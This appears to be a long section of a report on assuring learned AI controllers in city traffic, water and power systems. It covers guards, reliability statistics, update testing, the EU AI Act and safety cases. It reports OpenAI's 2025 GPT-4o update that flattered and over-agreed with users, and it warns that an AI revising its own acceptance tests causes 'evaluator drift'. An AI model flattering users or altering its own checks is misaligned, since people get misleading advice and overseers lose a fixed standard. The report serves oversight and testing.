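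Odinokov and Yavorskiy report no experiment testing their proposal and say they are working on a proof of concept in simulation. The abstract's claim that the framework can "guarantee safe urban mobility" therefore has no evidence behind it yet. Acting before a collision is imminent is sensible, and engineers could trace each training scene to a known hazard. But the envelope is a learned estimate, so the verified fallback will take over in time only if that estimate is right. A hazard missing from the list of known hazards may also be missing from the training scenes.

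### Should safety depend on the AI at all?

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes two approaches to this question. The dependability perspective requires near-complete understanding of every critical component. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for a neural network, so under this approach engineers trust the network as little as possible and rely on simpler guards. The trustworthiness perspective relies on evidence about the AI itself, for instance from its training, testing or mathematical analysis.

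*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) is an example of the trustworthiness approach. The researchers trained a heating controller in simulation, calculated how sharply its output could change with its inputs, and used the result to certify that the controller would stay within its limits with a margin of about 2°C. A certificate like this applies to one set of weights, so the analysis has to be repeated after each retraining, which makes it a poor fit for a controller that changes every day.

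Bloomfield and Rushby argue for guards partly because testing can prove so little. If a system has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about 50%. A pump controller that has run for a year without failing would have about an even chance of lasting a second. But if conventional methods have already made engineers 95% confident that a system has no faults, the same record supports about 10n further hours without failure. Engineers can reach that confidence for a rule as simple as the tank guard, but much less easily for a network with 41,000 weights.

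Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard may itself need AI to perceive the world. The tank guard needs only a gauge, but a guard that stops a signal from changing while someone is still crossing has to detect that person, probably with a camera and a neural network. If the network misses the person, the guard will approve a dangerous change. Simple sensors avoid this problem but cover fewer hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at junctions.

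Sometimes a city can change the task so that the guard doesn't need AI. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track. At a crossing, a fixed pedestrian signal long enough for slow walkers would protect most people without detecting anyone, though drivers would wait longer. If the city can accept the delay, changing the task is usually better than building a more advanced guard.

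### Separate sensors for the guard

Another reply is to give the guard its own sensors, so that one faulty reading can't mislead both the guard and the controller. But as with the utilities that had one component in common, even a rare shared cause of failure removes most of the protection. If the guard and the controller each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and one in 100 of those misses comes from something like fog that affects both, they will both miss about one pedestrian in a million, instead of one in 100 million if their failures were independent.

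Bloomfield and Rushby accept that different sensors usually help, but argue that nobody can feasibly prove that the sensors' failures are independent. Some scenes are hard for every sensor. Two sensors can also disagree, and the guard then risks either a false alarm or a missed hazard.

A system with good sensors can still fail if it combines their readings badly. In 2018, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona even though its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system changed its classification of her several times, from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle", and never correctly predicted her path.

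Bloomfield and Rushby prefer layers of protection like those in nuclear power. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a second system keeps it within a safe range, and a simple shutdown system acts if both fail. A water utility could do the same with a learned pump schedule, the calculated 8 m guard and a float switch that closes the inlet. The float switch would be crude, but it would rarely have to act and could still work if the level gauge failed. This seems the most convincing use of separate sensors, because the last layer doesn't need AI or require the sensors to agree.

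### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

A novelty alarm detects unusual inputs to the learning system. It could warn of a flood or a broken sensor before the controller does anything dangerous, but ordinary readings can also set it off.

A system that takes one reading a minute takes 1,440 a day. If 1% of ordinary readings trigger the alarm, the operator gets about 14 false alarms a day. If a real event happens once in 100 days and the alarm catches it, the operator sees about 1,440 false alarms for each real one. If each false alarm also moved the system to its fallback for half an hour, the fallback would run for about seven hours a day.

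Requiring three unusual readings in a row reduces false alarms, but less so when successive readings are similar, as readings a minute apart usually are. If the readings were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.01³ per reading, or about one false alarm every two years. If an unusual reading is followed by another half the time, the rule still gives nearly two false alarms a day. It also delays a real warning by two minutes, which matters little for a large tank but could be too long for a power line.

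Unfamiliar inputs aren't always dangerous either, since some traffic forecasts stayed accurate under large changes. A novelty alarm is therefore better used to show staff what to examine, or to pause online learning, than to switch off a service automatically. The guard on actions can stay active throughout.

### Can people take over in time?

People can recognise a situation that nobody planned for, so a human takeover is the natural last resort. How much time they have depends on the equipment. When the gauge reads 7.6 m, the level in the tank may really be 7.8 m. If it rises by 0.3 m every ten minutes, it could reach the limit in less than seven minutes. An operator who needs two minutes to notice the alarm, five to find the cause and three to close a valve would be too late. The alarm would have to sound at a reading of 7.5 m or lower.

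Sharma and Pursiainen assign automatic control to power grid tasks that people are too slow to perform, such as balancing loads within milliseconds. They reserve human approval for slower decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore a service. This division is more realistic than the general demand in much official advice that a person stay involved.

There can also be too few staff, as when requests from Waymo's cars came in faster than remote workers replied. An emergency is a bad time to ask someone to interpret an unfamiliar system. Sharma and Pursiainen note that under stress people make more misjudgements, narrow their attention and tolerate less complexity. A stream of alerts can make this worse.

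Even an operator with enough time may accept the system's output without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. If a controller's advice is right 999 times in 1,000, an operator who approves everything will be right just as often, and may not notice that they have stopped checking. One remedy is to show the operator an independent reading before the recommendation. Another is to put deliberate errors in training exercises and measure how many the staff catch.

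Operators may also lose their manual skills. If a learning system runs a plant 99.9% of the time, people operate it for less than nine hours a year. Split among ten operators, that is under an hour each, and much of it may come during emergencies. With a better guard, they would get even less practice. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend simulation-based training and exercises, and a utility could also schedule manual shifts on quiet days.

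Trials in which humans correct the controller also need careful interpretation. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) combines a learned voltage controller with human intervention that corrects actions likely to break voltage limits. The researchers say the result shows less unsafe exploration but doesn't by itself establish that the controller is safe without human intervention. A city that tests a controller with an engineer watching hasn't tested how it will behave when it runs unattended at night.

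## What must be checked again when a system changes?

A verified runtime guard stays valid when the learning system behind it changes, but test results apply only to the version tested. After each update, an operator has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies and how to gather new evidence without endangering the service.

### What a failure-free record proves

A city runs 100 learned signal controllers, and counts it as a failure whenever one of them keeps a driver waiting more than ten minutes for a green. One junction operating for one day is a junction-day. If the chance of failure is p on every junction-day, and the days are independent, the chance of no failures in n junction-days is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

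(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 per junction-day, the city needs 30,000 junction-days without a failure, or 100 junctions for 300 days. At that rate, it could still expect nearly four failures a year across those 100 junctions. One failure during the trial raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of junction-days, and the city would need about 170 more days to support the same claim.

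If the supplier replaces the model every month and the city discards the old record each time, each version collects only 3,000 junction-days, which supports a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Even after 20 years without a failure, the city could not claim a lower failure rate for the version in use.

The formula also assumes that junctions fail independently, which is doubtful when all 100 run the same software in the same weather. A rough correction is to divide the number of junction-days by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of junctions and ρ is the correlation between their failures on the same day.

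| Correlation, ρ | Equivalent independent junction-days | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 15,100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,750 | 1 in 900 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in practice, yet it halves the value of the record. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, shows that assessors don't have to assume tests are independent. They can include their doubts about independence in the calculation and see whether their confidence in the system changes much.

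No correction can make up for conditions that never occurred during the trial. For example, a 300-day trial has about an 8% chance of including an ice storm of a kind that comes once in ten years.

Testing for the most dangerous failures would take impractically long. To show that two conflicting greens appear less than once in 10 million junction-days, the city would need 30 million failure-free junction-days, which would take it more than 800 years. Littlewood and Strigini made this argument in 1993 about systems such as airliner controls, where the target can be one failure in a billion hours. They also doubted that other evidence, such as a careful development process, could make up for the missing tests. This is a strong reason to leave the protection against conflicting greens to the simple software around the controller.

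### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Throwing away the whole record after a small update seems too strict. The city could instead count each old junction-day as a fraction of a new one. If it keeps a share s of its evidence at every monthly update, the total by the end of each month settles at

3,000 / (1 − s) junction-days.

With s = 0.5, that is 6,000 junction-days, enough to support a claim of 1 in 2,000. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, the city would have to keep 90% of its evidence at every update. Whether it can keep that much is a judgement about how similar the two versions are, which the city cannot derive from the failure record.

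Bayesian methods make that judgement explicit by starting from a stated degree of belief and revising it as evidence arrives. In conservative Bayesian methods, assessors state only beliefs they can defend, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Many more detailed beliefs would fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates such worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes work from 2020 on systems that replace an older one or move to a new setting. The old record can support a claim about the new system if there is evidence that the new system is "no worse" than the old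 one.

If engineers think there is a 5% chance that an update contains a serious fault, one that would cause a failure on 1 junction-day in 100, then the chance of failure on the first junction-day is at least 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, however good the old version's record. A version with the fault would have only a 4.9% chance of running for three days across the whole city (300 junction-days) without a failure. If the update does so, the probability that it contains the fault falls to about 0.3%, and the fault's contribution to the failure rate falls to roughly 1 in 39,000 per junction-day.

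A few days of operation can therefore rule out gross faults, provided that they would show in that week's weather. Faults that are rarer or slower to appear take much longer to rule out. "No worse" also has to mean no worse on the failures that matter. The retrained water-demand model that no longer accounted for hydrant use was more accurate on average but less accurate during a fire, so its average error would have been poor grounds for continuing to rely on the old evidence.

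### Which tests to repeat

European product law sensibly limits the retesting of ordinary machines. Official EU guidance says that after a substantial change, manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change didn't affect, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes this paper.) The paper sorts changes to AI systems into four layers, which a water utility could use as a checklist.

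| What changed | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier retrains the demand forecast | Everyday accuracy, every stored emergency, and the systems that use the forecast |
| The system around the model | A maintenance agent gains a tool that edits alarm thresholds | What the agent can do by combining the new tool with its old ones |
| A safeguard | Staff raise the guard's limit on a tank from 8 m to 8.2 m | The guard's calculation, and whether the fallback still acts in time |
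| People and responsibilities | The night shift drops from two operators to one | Whether one person can respond before harm occurs |

The utility should add its own equipment to the list, because a stronger pump can invalidate a guard even if nobody touches the software.

Engineers can usually say which parts of a plant a replacement valve affects. But retraining a neural network may change every weight, so they can't tell which behaviour has stayed the same without comparing the old and new versions.

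Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to measure how much a modification changes a model's behaviour in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. Testers can compare the two versions directly, either by their scores on different abilities or answer by answer. Or they can estimate the difference from the size of the modification, such as the amount of computation or new data used. The estimate is quicker, but researchers would first have to establish how well it predicts behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for calling a model new, because they regard that as a matter of law and policy.

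When a system changes, it is worth comparing the old and new versions' answers case by case. If two versions of a leak detector each classify 95% of cases correctly but make different errors, they could disagree on up to 10% of cases. If the new errors are all in one old district with cast-iron pipes, the overall score will not show it.

Gong and colleagues recommend evaluating a self-improving system at several scales, including each accepted update and the whole sequence of updates, because harm can build up gradually. If a utility allows each version to do up to 1% worse in emergencies than the one before it, 24 monthly updates could each pass and together leave performance 21% below the start (0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79). Comparing every version with the first approved one as well as the previous one would prevent this. The tests also need to be checked against their original version. Gong and colleagues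 warn of "evaluator drift", in which the criteria for accepting updates change too, so a utility that lets an AI system revise its own test set could lose its fixed standard for comparison.

### Releasing a new version in stages

Careful operators expose the public to a new version gradually. They usually test it in simulation, then run it alongside the old version without acting on its outputs, then release it on a limited scale before releasing it fully. They monitor it throughout and make sure they can switch back to the old version.

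CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to begin testing on infrastructure built for that purpose. Early tests use crude set-ups that allow quick repetition. Later ones are more realistic and include "hardware in the loop", in which real control equipment operates a simulated process. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular installation that engineers keep updated with data from the real one. A city can use one to test how a new signal controller handles floods and broken detectors without disrupting anyone's journey.

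A simulator can run 30,000 junction-days in a short time, but these bound the failure rate only in the simulator. If simulated drivers never block a junction, no number of simulated days will show what the controller does when real drivers block it.

In **silent running**, the new version receives live readings and computes decisions, but only the old version operates the equipment. Engineers study where the two disagree. If 100 junctions each make 1,000 decisions a day and the versions differ on 2% of them, there are 2,000 disagreements a day, too many to read. Engineers could start with the proposals that the runtime guard would have refused. A rise from four such proposals a day to 40 would be a good reason to stop.

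Silent running works well for forecasts, because a utility can compare the old and new versions' forecasts with what people use. It works less well for controllers. If the old version extends a green light that the new one would have ended, the queues that follow result from the old version's decision. Engineers can see how the new version would respond to those queues, but they never see the effects of its own decisions.

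**Limited release.** The new version now operates a few sites. The table shows the chance that a fault appears at least once during a trial and how many failures the public could expect at the higher fault rate if nobody stopped the trial.

| Trial | Junction-days | Fault on 1 day in 1,000: chance of seeing it | Fault on 1 day in 100: chance of seeing it | Expected failures at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
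| 5 junctions, 2 weeks | 70 | 7% | 51% | 0.7 |
| 20 junctions, 4 weeks | 560 | 43% | 99.6% | 5.6 |
| 100 junctions, 4 weeks | 2,800 | 94% | nearly 100% | 28 |

A small trial is useful mainly for limiting harm and is weak evidence of safety. It misses problems that arise only when many sites change together, like the car chargers that all started at midnight. A city that tests only quiet junctions will learn little about busy ones, although it could reasonably leave the junction outside the fire station until last.

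CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and of other components that rely on them. They also recommend setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control. The thresholds work best if staff choose them before the release, when nobody is yet under pressure to defend it as a success.

A threshold can be too sensitive. If average delay is normally 30 seconds and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, a rule that withdraws the new version whenever the daily average exceeds 36 seconds has a nearly 50% chance of a false alarm during a four-week trial. Raising the threshold to 39 seconds reduces that chance to about 4%. A single safety failure, however, should be enough to stop the trial.

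The city also needs to rehearse rollback, because the old version may not be able to read data in the format that the new one introduced, and an agent restored to its old program could still load lessons that the new one saved. The old version may also be out of date, since it was presumably replaced for a reason. The city therefore has to keep fixed signal plans or manual pumping available as a fallback, even if it keeps every earlier model.

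### Measuring drift with the population stability index

Monitoring needs some way to express how far the readings have moved since training. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides the readings into bins and compares the share in each bin at training, e, with the share now, c:

PSI = Σ (c − e) × ln(c / e).

When the supplier trained the model, traffic at one set of junctions was light in 50% of hours, moderate in 30% and heavy in 20%. Traffic is now light in 35% of hours and heavy in 35%, while the moderate share is still 30%.

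| Traffic | At training, e | Now, c | c − e | ln(c / e) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.054 |
| Moderate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |

The total is about 0.14, which is a moderate shift by the usual rule of thumb. Values below 0.1 indicate little change, and values above 0.25 indicate a large shift. These cut-offs don't measure how much accuracy the model has lost, and the traffic-forecasting tests showed that a large shift in the inputs can be harmless.

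The index can also stay low through changes that matter a great deal:

- A change within a bin. If "heavy" means more than 20 cars and the typical heavy queue grows from 22 to 40, the shares stay the same and the PSI is zero.
- A change in how two readings relate. Rainfall and sewer level can each keep their usual distribution while a blockage breaks the link between them.
- A change in the outcome alone, as with the new water tariff.
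- A change in timing. If the morning peak moves from 8 a.m. to 6 a.m., the city still has the same number of heavy hours.
- The loss of rare cases. If emergency readings fall from 1% of the data to 0.1%, perhaps because a sensor has failed, the PSI is only about 0.02.

Small samples, by contrast, cause false alarms. Comparing 50 new readings with a large reference set in ten bins gives a population stability index (PSI) of about 0.18 on average even if nothing has changed, so a weekly check on a few dozen readings would often indicate a shift that isn't there.

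The PSI also depends on which data the analyst uses as the reference. If the traffic shares above had moved in five equal monthly steps and the analyst had compared each month with the month before, every step would have scored about 0.006. An attacker who shifts readings slowly would benefit from the same mistake. The PSI is easy to compute and worth computing against the original training data, but errors in the model's output and a separate test on stored emergencies are better guides to whether the city should act.

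### Which city systems the EU AI Act covers

Re-checking has so far been a matter of good practice, but the EU's AI Act makes some of it compulsory for high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) interpret that phrase, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning.

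McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, sets out three conditions, all of which a system must meet. It must be a safety component, one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It must be used for one of the listed services. And the organisation using it must have the formal status of a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same pump controller could therefore be high-risk at a large utility but fall outside this category at a small one.

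The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line.

| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Traffic analysis that offers insights but triggers no changes |
| Water | An AI pressure sensor; a prediction of sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Predictive maintenance, where separate safety systems keep working |
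| Electricity | Detection of anomalies to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability | Forecasts of demand; forecasts of grid imbalance; warnings of coming outages |

Learned signal controllers are clearly in scope if the operator has the right status, but most forecasts are not. The draft accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalance could affect grid stability, but excludes such forecasts because they have no direct link to the harm. It would probably also exclude a water-demand forecast, even one that left a city's tanks 10% short in a heatwave. This is a gap because forecasting models are among the systems most likely to drift or to need frequent retraining.

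The boundary of the high-risk category also looks unstable in places. Anomaly detection is high-risk when it supports decisions about grid stability, but not when it flags anomalies for a human operator to check. A supplier might move a product from one category to the other mainly by describing it differently.

Under Article 15 of the Act, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning. A route-advice service that retrains on traffic it has diverted has this kind of loop, though it might not count as high-risk because it only gives advice.

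The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for these duties in infrastructure and similar uses. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

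McCann FitzGerald reports that high-risk systems in use before 2 December 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, while those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many city systems would come under the 2030 deadline. A private utility could install a learned controller in November 2027 and avoid the duties for high-risk systems until it significantly changed the design. This exemption might discourage the utility from redesigning the controller to make it safer.

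### When does an update count as a new system?

Under the Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. For infrastructure, the provider (normally the supplier) carries out that check itself.

A change to a system already on the market or in service is substantial if the provider's original assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A third party that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. A utility could become the provider by retraining a supplier's controller on its own data.

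The European Commission's *Recital 128* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes that such a system makes to its own functioning are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. Nightly online learning could therefore continue for years without a new assessment.

It is less clear how to assess changes that haven't happened yet. One approach would be to prove a limit on how much a given amount of further training can change a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that does this, and doubt that one will appear soon. They note that deep learning in general gives no guarantee, before a model is trained on new data, about what it will become.

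Their doubts concern large general-purpose models, and some city systems are simpler. The signal that shifts its green time by at most two seconds a night could also have a total limit of ten seconds, which would bound its cumulative drift. For a neural network, the limits fixed in advance could be those its runtime guard enforces. A guard doesn't ensure that the service runs well, so the provider would still need to test performance after each round of learning.

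CERRE points out that providers choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A broad one allows more updates without a new assessment, but the provider also makes more promises about versions that don't exist yet. Even routine retraining can require a new assessment or not, depending on what the provider wrote at the beginning.

A change can disrupt other systems even when the provider planned it properly. CERRE gives the example of a hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and the third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The fourth uses the third system's output to help allocate beds. When the first supplier recalibrates its model on newer patients, the model becomes more accurate for the elderly and the update stays within its approved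 plan. But a "high-risk" score now describes a different group of patients, so the dosing and alarm systems may receive inputs outside the range their suppliers tested.

A water utility could meet the same problem with a demand forecast that feeds a pump schedule. Suppose the old forecast ran 5% high, and engineers set the schedule to pump 5% less than the forecast. If the forecast were then corrected, the pumps would supply 5% less water than the city needs every day. No one would have made a substantial modification, and each component would pass its own tests. The utility could catch the error only by testing the whole chain, which requires knowing which systems use the forecast.

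### Do medical change plans suit a city?

The most developed model for planning updates in advance comes from US medicine. The FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, published its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer that follows a plan the FDA has reviewed can update its device without a new application for each change the plan covers. Changes outside the plan may still need one.

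A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. A plan on those lines for a water-demand forecast might read:

1. Changes: the supplier may retrain the model once a month on new data from the same sensors. It may not add inputs or forecast for another district.
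2. Method: every training set includes all recorded fires, floods and heatwaves. The new version runs silently for two weeks. It must be at least as accurate as the current version on ordinary days, and no more than 2% worse than the first approved version in any type of emergency.
3. Impact: the assessment lists the pump schedule and every other system that reads the forecast, and states what would happen to each if the forecast were 10% too low.

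Adding a new sensor would fall outside this plan and need a fresh review. The same would apply if the model failed a test and the supplier wanted to relax the test instead of withdrawing the model.

This would suit many city systems. It fits models that a supplier retrains on a schedule, where results arrive quickly enough to check, and it makes the supplier choose its tests before it knows whether the new version will pass them. For forecasts that the AI Act does not cover, a utility could write the same terms into its contract.

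The comparison with medicine is weaker in three respects. First, a signal controller changes the traffic that it and its neighbours will measure a minute later, while a program that reads scans does not usually alter the next patient's scan, so tests on stored data are less informative for the controller. Second, junctions differ in layout and in the people who use them, and a plan that works in one district may need local limits in another. Third, the FDA reviews a medical plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, while the AI Act leaves infrastructure providers to assess their own plans.

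Agents fit this kind of plan worst, because a plan has to list the intended changes and nobody can list the tools that an agent will write for itself next month. A city could plan for narrower changes, for example by letting an agent save notes but requiring an engineer's approval before it creates a tool or acts on a new lesson. CERRE sees a related problem in the Act, which attaches duties to a system's intended purpose, while an agent with wide access might take up a high-risk task that no operator assigned to it.

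### Updates the operator did not ask for

All of this assumes that the operator knows about the change. In another of CERRE's examples, a supplier replaces the general-purpose model in its product with a newer one, which changes the accuracy of the whole system. Whether that is a substantial modification again depends on what the original assessment foresaw. A city whose permit assistant runs on a supplier's server might learn of such a change only when the assistant starts answering differently.

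Even a supplier with far more testing capacity than a city can misjudge an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In late April 2025 the company finished rolling out a version that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI said that its standard test results had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead.

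The limited release failed here because it measured users' approval, and people tend to like being agreed with, so their approval counted in favour of the fault. A city could make the same mistake by judging a permit assistant on residents' ratings, since an assistant that told everyone their extension needed no permit would probably score well for a while. The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the earlier version and could restore it for everyone within days, but it could not take back advice that people had already followed.

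CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators use their contracts to keep some control. Suppliers should disclose how their products use AI and where the models are hosted, and should tell customers if they find signs that a model can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should be able to switch AI features off, and should ask whether the product can run on their own premises or without a constant connection to the supplier. A city could also add contract terms for a fixed version number, notice of any new version, and the right to test that version before accepting it.

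A right to refuse updates carries a risk, because some updates repair security holes. If the utility delays every update by two months for testing, it could leave a known weakness open to ordinary intruders. The contract should therefore require suppliers to deliver security repairs separately from new models, so that the utility can install the repairs at once and spend longer testing the models. Suppliers may object that maintaining the two separately is expensive, and they may refuse to do it for a small customer.

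Cities can also look for changes that nobody announced. The permit office could put the same 200 questions to its assistant every night. If random variation normally changes the substance of about four answers, and one night 30 change, somebody has probably altered the model, its instructions or the documents it reads. Some questions need to have a pleasing answer that is wrong, because the test would otherwise miss the sort of fault that OpenAI released. In one, for example, a resident could insist that a loft conversion needs no permit when it does.

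## How is the case for a city system made, and who checks it?

A clean test record, a guard calculation and an update plan each support part of the claim that a system is safe. An assurance case joins them and shows what else fails if one of them is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a hierarchy in which evidence such as measurements and tests supports small claims, and an argument leads from those to one main claim about the whole system.

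Someone then has to check the case, which may be harder for a city than getting it written, because the supplier knows the model best and also gains the most from its approval.

### A case for one signal controller

Suppose a city wants a learned controller at a four-way junction. The supplier trained it in simulation, froze its weights and plans to retrain it every six months. A simple guard between the network and the lamps prevents conflicting greens and enforces the time that pedestrians get to clear the road. The top claim might read:

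"Under the stated operating conditions, version 3 of the controller, with its guard, is no more dangerous to people at this junction than the actuated signal it replaces. This claim applies only until the city installs version 4."

The claim specifies a version, a place, a comparison and an end point, each of which limits what the evidence has to show. This makes it much easier to test than a general claim such as "The controller is safe."

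The operating conditions could be a speed limit of 50 km/h, no more than 1,800 vehicles an hour, at least 11 of the 12 lane detectors working, and no police officer directing traffic. If any of these conditions isn't met, the junction switches to a fixed timing plan, so the case has to cover that plan too.

The next step is to identify the hazards. The worst would be conflicting streams of traffic getting a green light at the same time. Cars could also get a green while someone is still crossing, a fire engine could get stuck behind a red light, or people could wait so long that they lose patience and cross on red. Removing one hazard can create another. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system, which can itself fail. At the junction, if a rule gives fire engines priority, a prankster could imitate one to get a green light.

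The table sets out five sub-claims that the top claim depends on. The trials and surveys in it are invented for the example.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt left open | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions: the junction switches to the fixed plan when it leaves its operating conditions | 40 trials in which engineers unplugged detectors | A broken detector may report zero cars, which looks like an empty road | A detector reports no cars for an hour while a camera shows a queue |
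| Data: the traffic in training resembles the traffic here | A year of local counts, compared with the simulator's | The year included no major roadworks nearby | A new school doubles the morning flow on one approach |
| Model: nobody waits long enough to be tempted to cross on red | Simulation, and four weeks at a similar junction | Few cyclists used that junction | A cyclist waits ten minutes at night |
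| Guard: conflicting traffic never gets a green together, and walkers have time to cross | Proof of the guard's logic, lamp tests, a survey of walking speeds | The survey may have missed slow walkers | Video shows people still on the crossing when cars get a green |
| Updates: no new version takes control before it passes the agreed tests | Release records and a rehearsed rollback | The supplier may change something outside the model | The software in the cabinet differs from the approved copy |

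The guard claim can fail without any change to the software. If the crossing is 14 m wide and the guard allows 12 seconds to clear it, anyone who walks at 1.2 m a second has just enough time (14 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 11.7). Then a care home opens on the corner, and its residents, who walk at 0.8 m a second, need 17.5 seconds. The claim is now false, even though the guard still does exactly what the engineers proved. Bloomfield and Rushby consider assumptions like this, about a system's surroundings, to be often the most difficult and error-prone part of the whole engineering effort.

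The city could raise the clearance time to 18 seconds. But that would take green time away from cars, and the supplier trained the controller with 12 seconds, so the evidence on waiting times would need checking again.

Some observations undermine the evidence for a claim but leave the claim itself undecided. Suppose an engineer discovers that the detectors at the trial junction don't register bicycles. The four weeks of waiting times are then no evidence of how long cyclists waited. Perhaps no cyclist ever waited long, but the city has lost its reason for believing so, and it would be a mistake to carry on just because nobody has complained.

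### How much confidence survives the argument

Suppose reviewers are 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims. The top claim needs all of them, so the reviewers can be at least

1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75%

sure that it is properly supported, however the doubts overlap. If the doubts are independent, the figure is about 77%. Five fairly strong sub-claims therefore make a rather weak case.

The ban on conflicting greens depends on much less. It holds if the guard's logic is correct and the lamps respond to it correctly. If the reviewers are 99% confident in each, they can be at least 98% confident that the ban holds. For its worst hazards, the city should rely on short branches of the argument like this one, which don't involve the neural network. These percentages are judgements, useful mainly for showing which branch most needs work.

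The case also depends on records. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that logging can be a critical function, since investigators need it after a failure. They mention how hard it was to prove faults in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose unreliable records led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of people who ran local branches. If the junction's controller doesn't store what its detectors reported, the city can't tell after a collision which of the five sub-claims failed.

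### Methods for building a case

Researchers at the University of York have published two methods that a supplier could follow. AMLAS, from 2021, covers a single machine-learning component in six stages: define its role in the system's safety, write its safety requirements, gather the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. Each stage provides part of the safety argument. If a camera at the junction has to detect people on the crossing, the requirement might be that it finds 99.9% of them, including on wet nights. The supplier then has to include enough wet nights in the data and report the test results for them separately.

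When a system changes, AMLAS helps mostly by showing which stage to restart from. A supplier that retrains the camera's model, for example, can go back to the data stage without changing the requirement. The method fits some systems badly because York wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before installation. A signal controller that trains by trial and error has no labelled examples, and one that keeps learning in service never finishes the training stage.

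SACE, from 2022, covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings. It starts with the operating context and the scenarios that could become dangerous, and a later step covers what the system does outside that context. Working through that step would have led the city to think about who uses the crossing now and who might use it in five years. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), also from York, widens the case further by weighing safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness. At the junction, safety and privacy conflict because the camera that protects pedestrians also films them.

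AMLAS has had a public trial. In 2022, a Swedish-led team used it to write a complete case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians. The team demonstrated the system in a simulator, so the trial shows that engineers can complete the method, but not whether the case would remain valid on a road.

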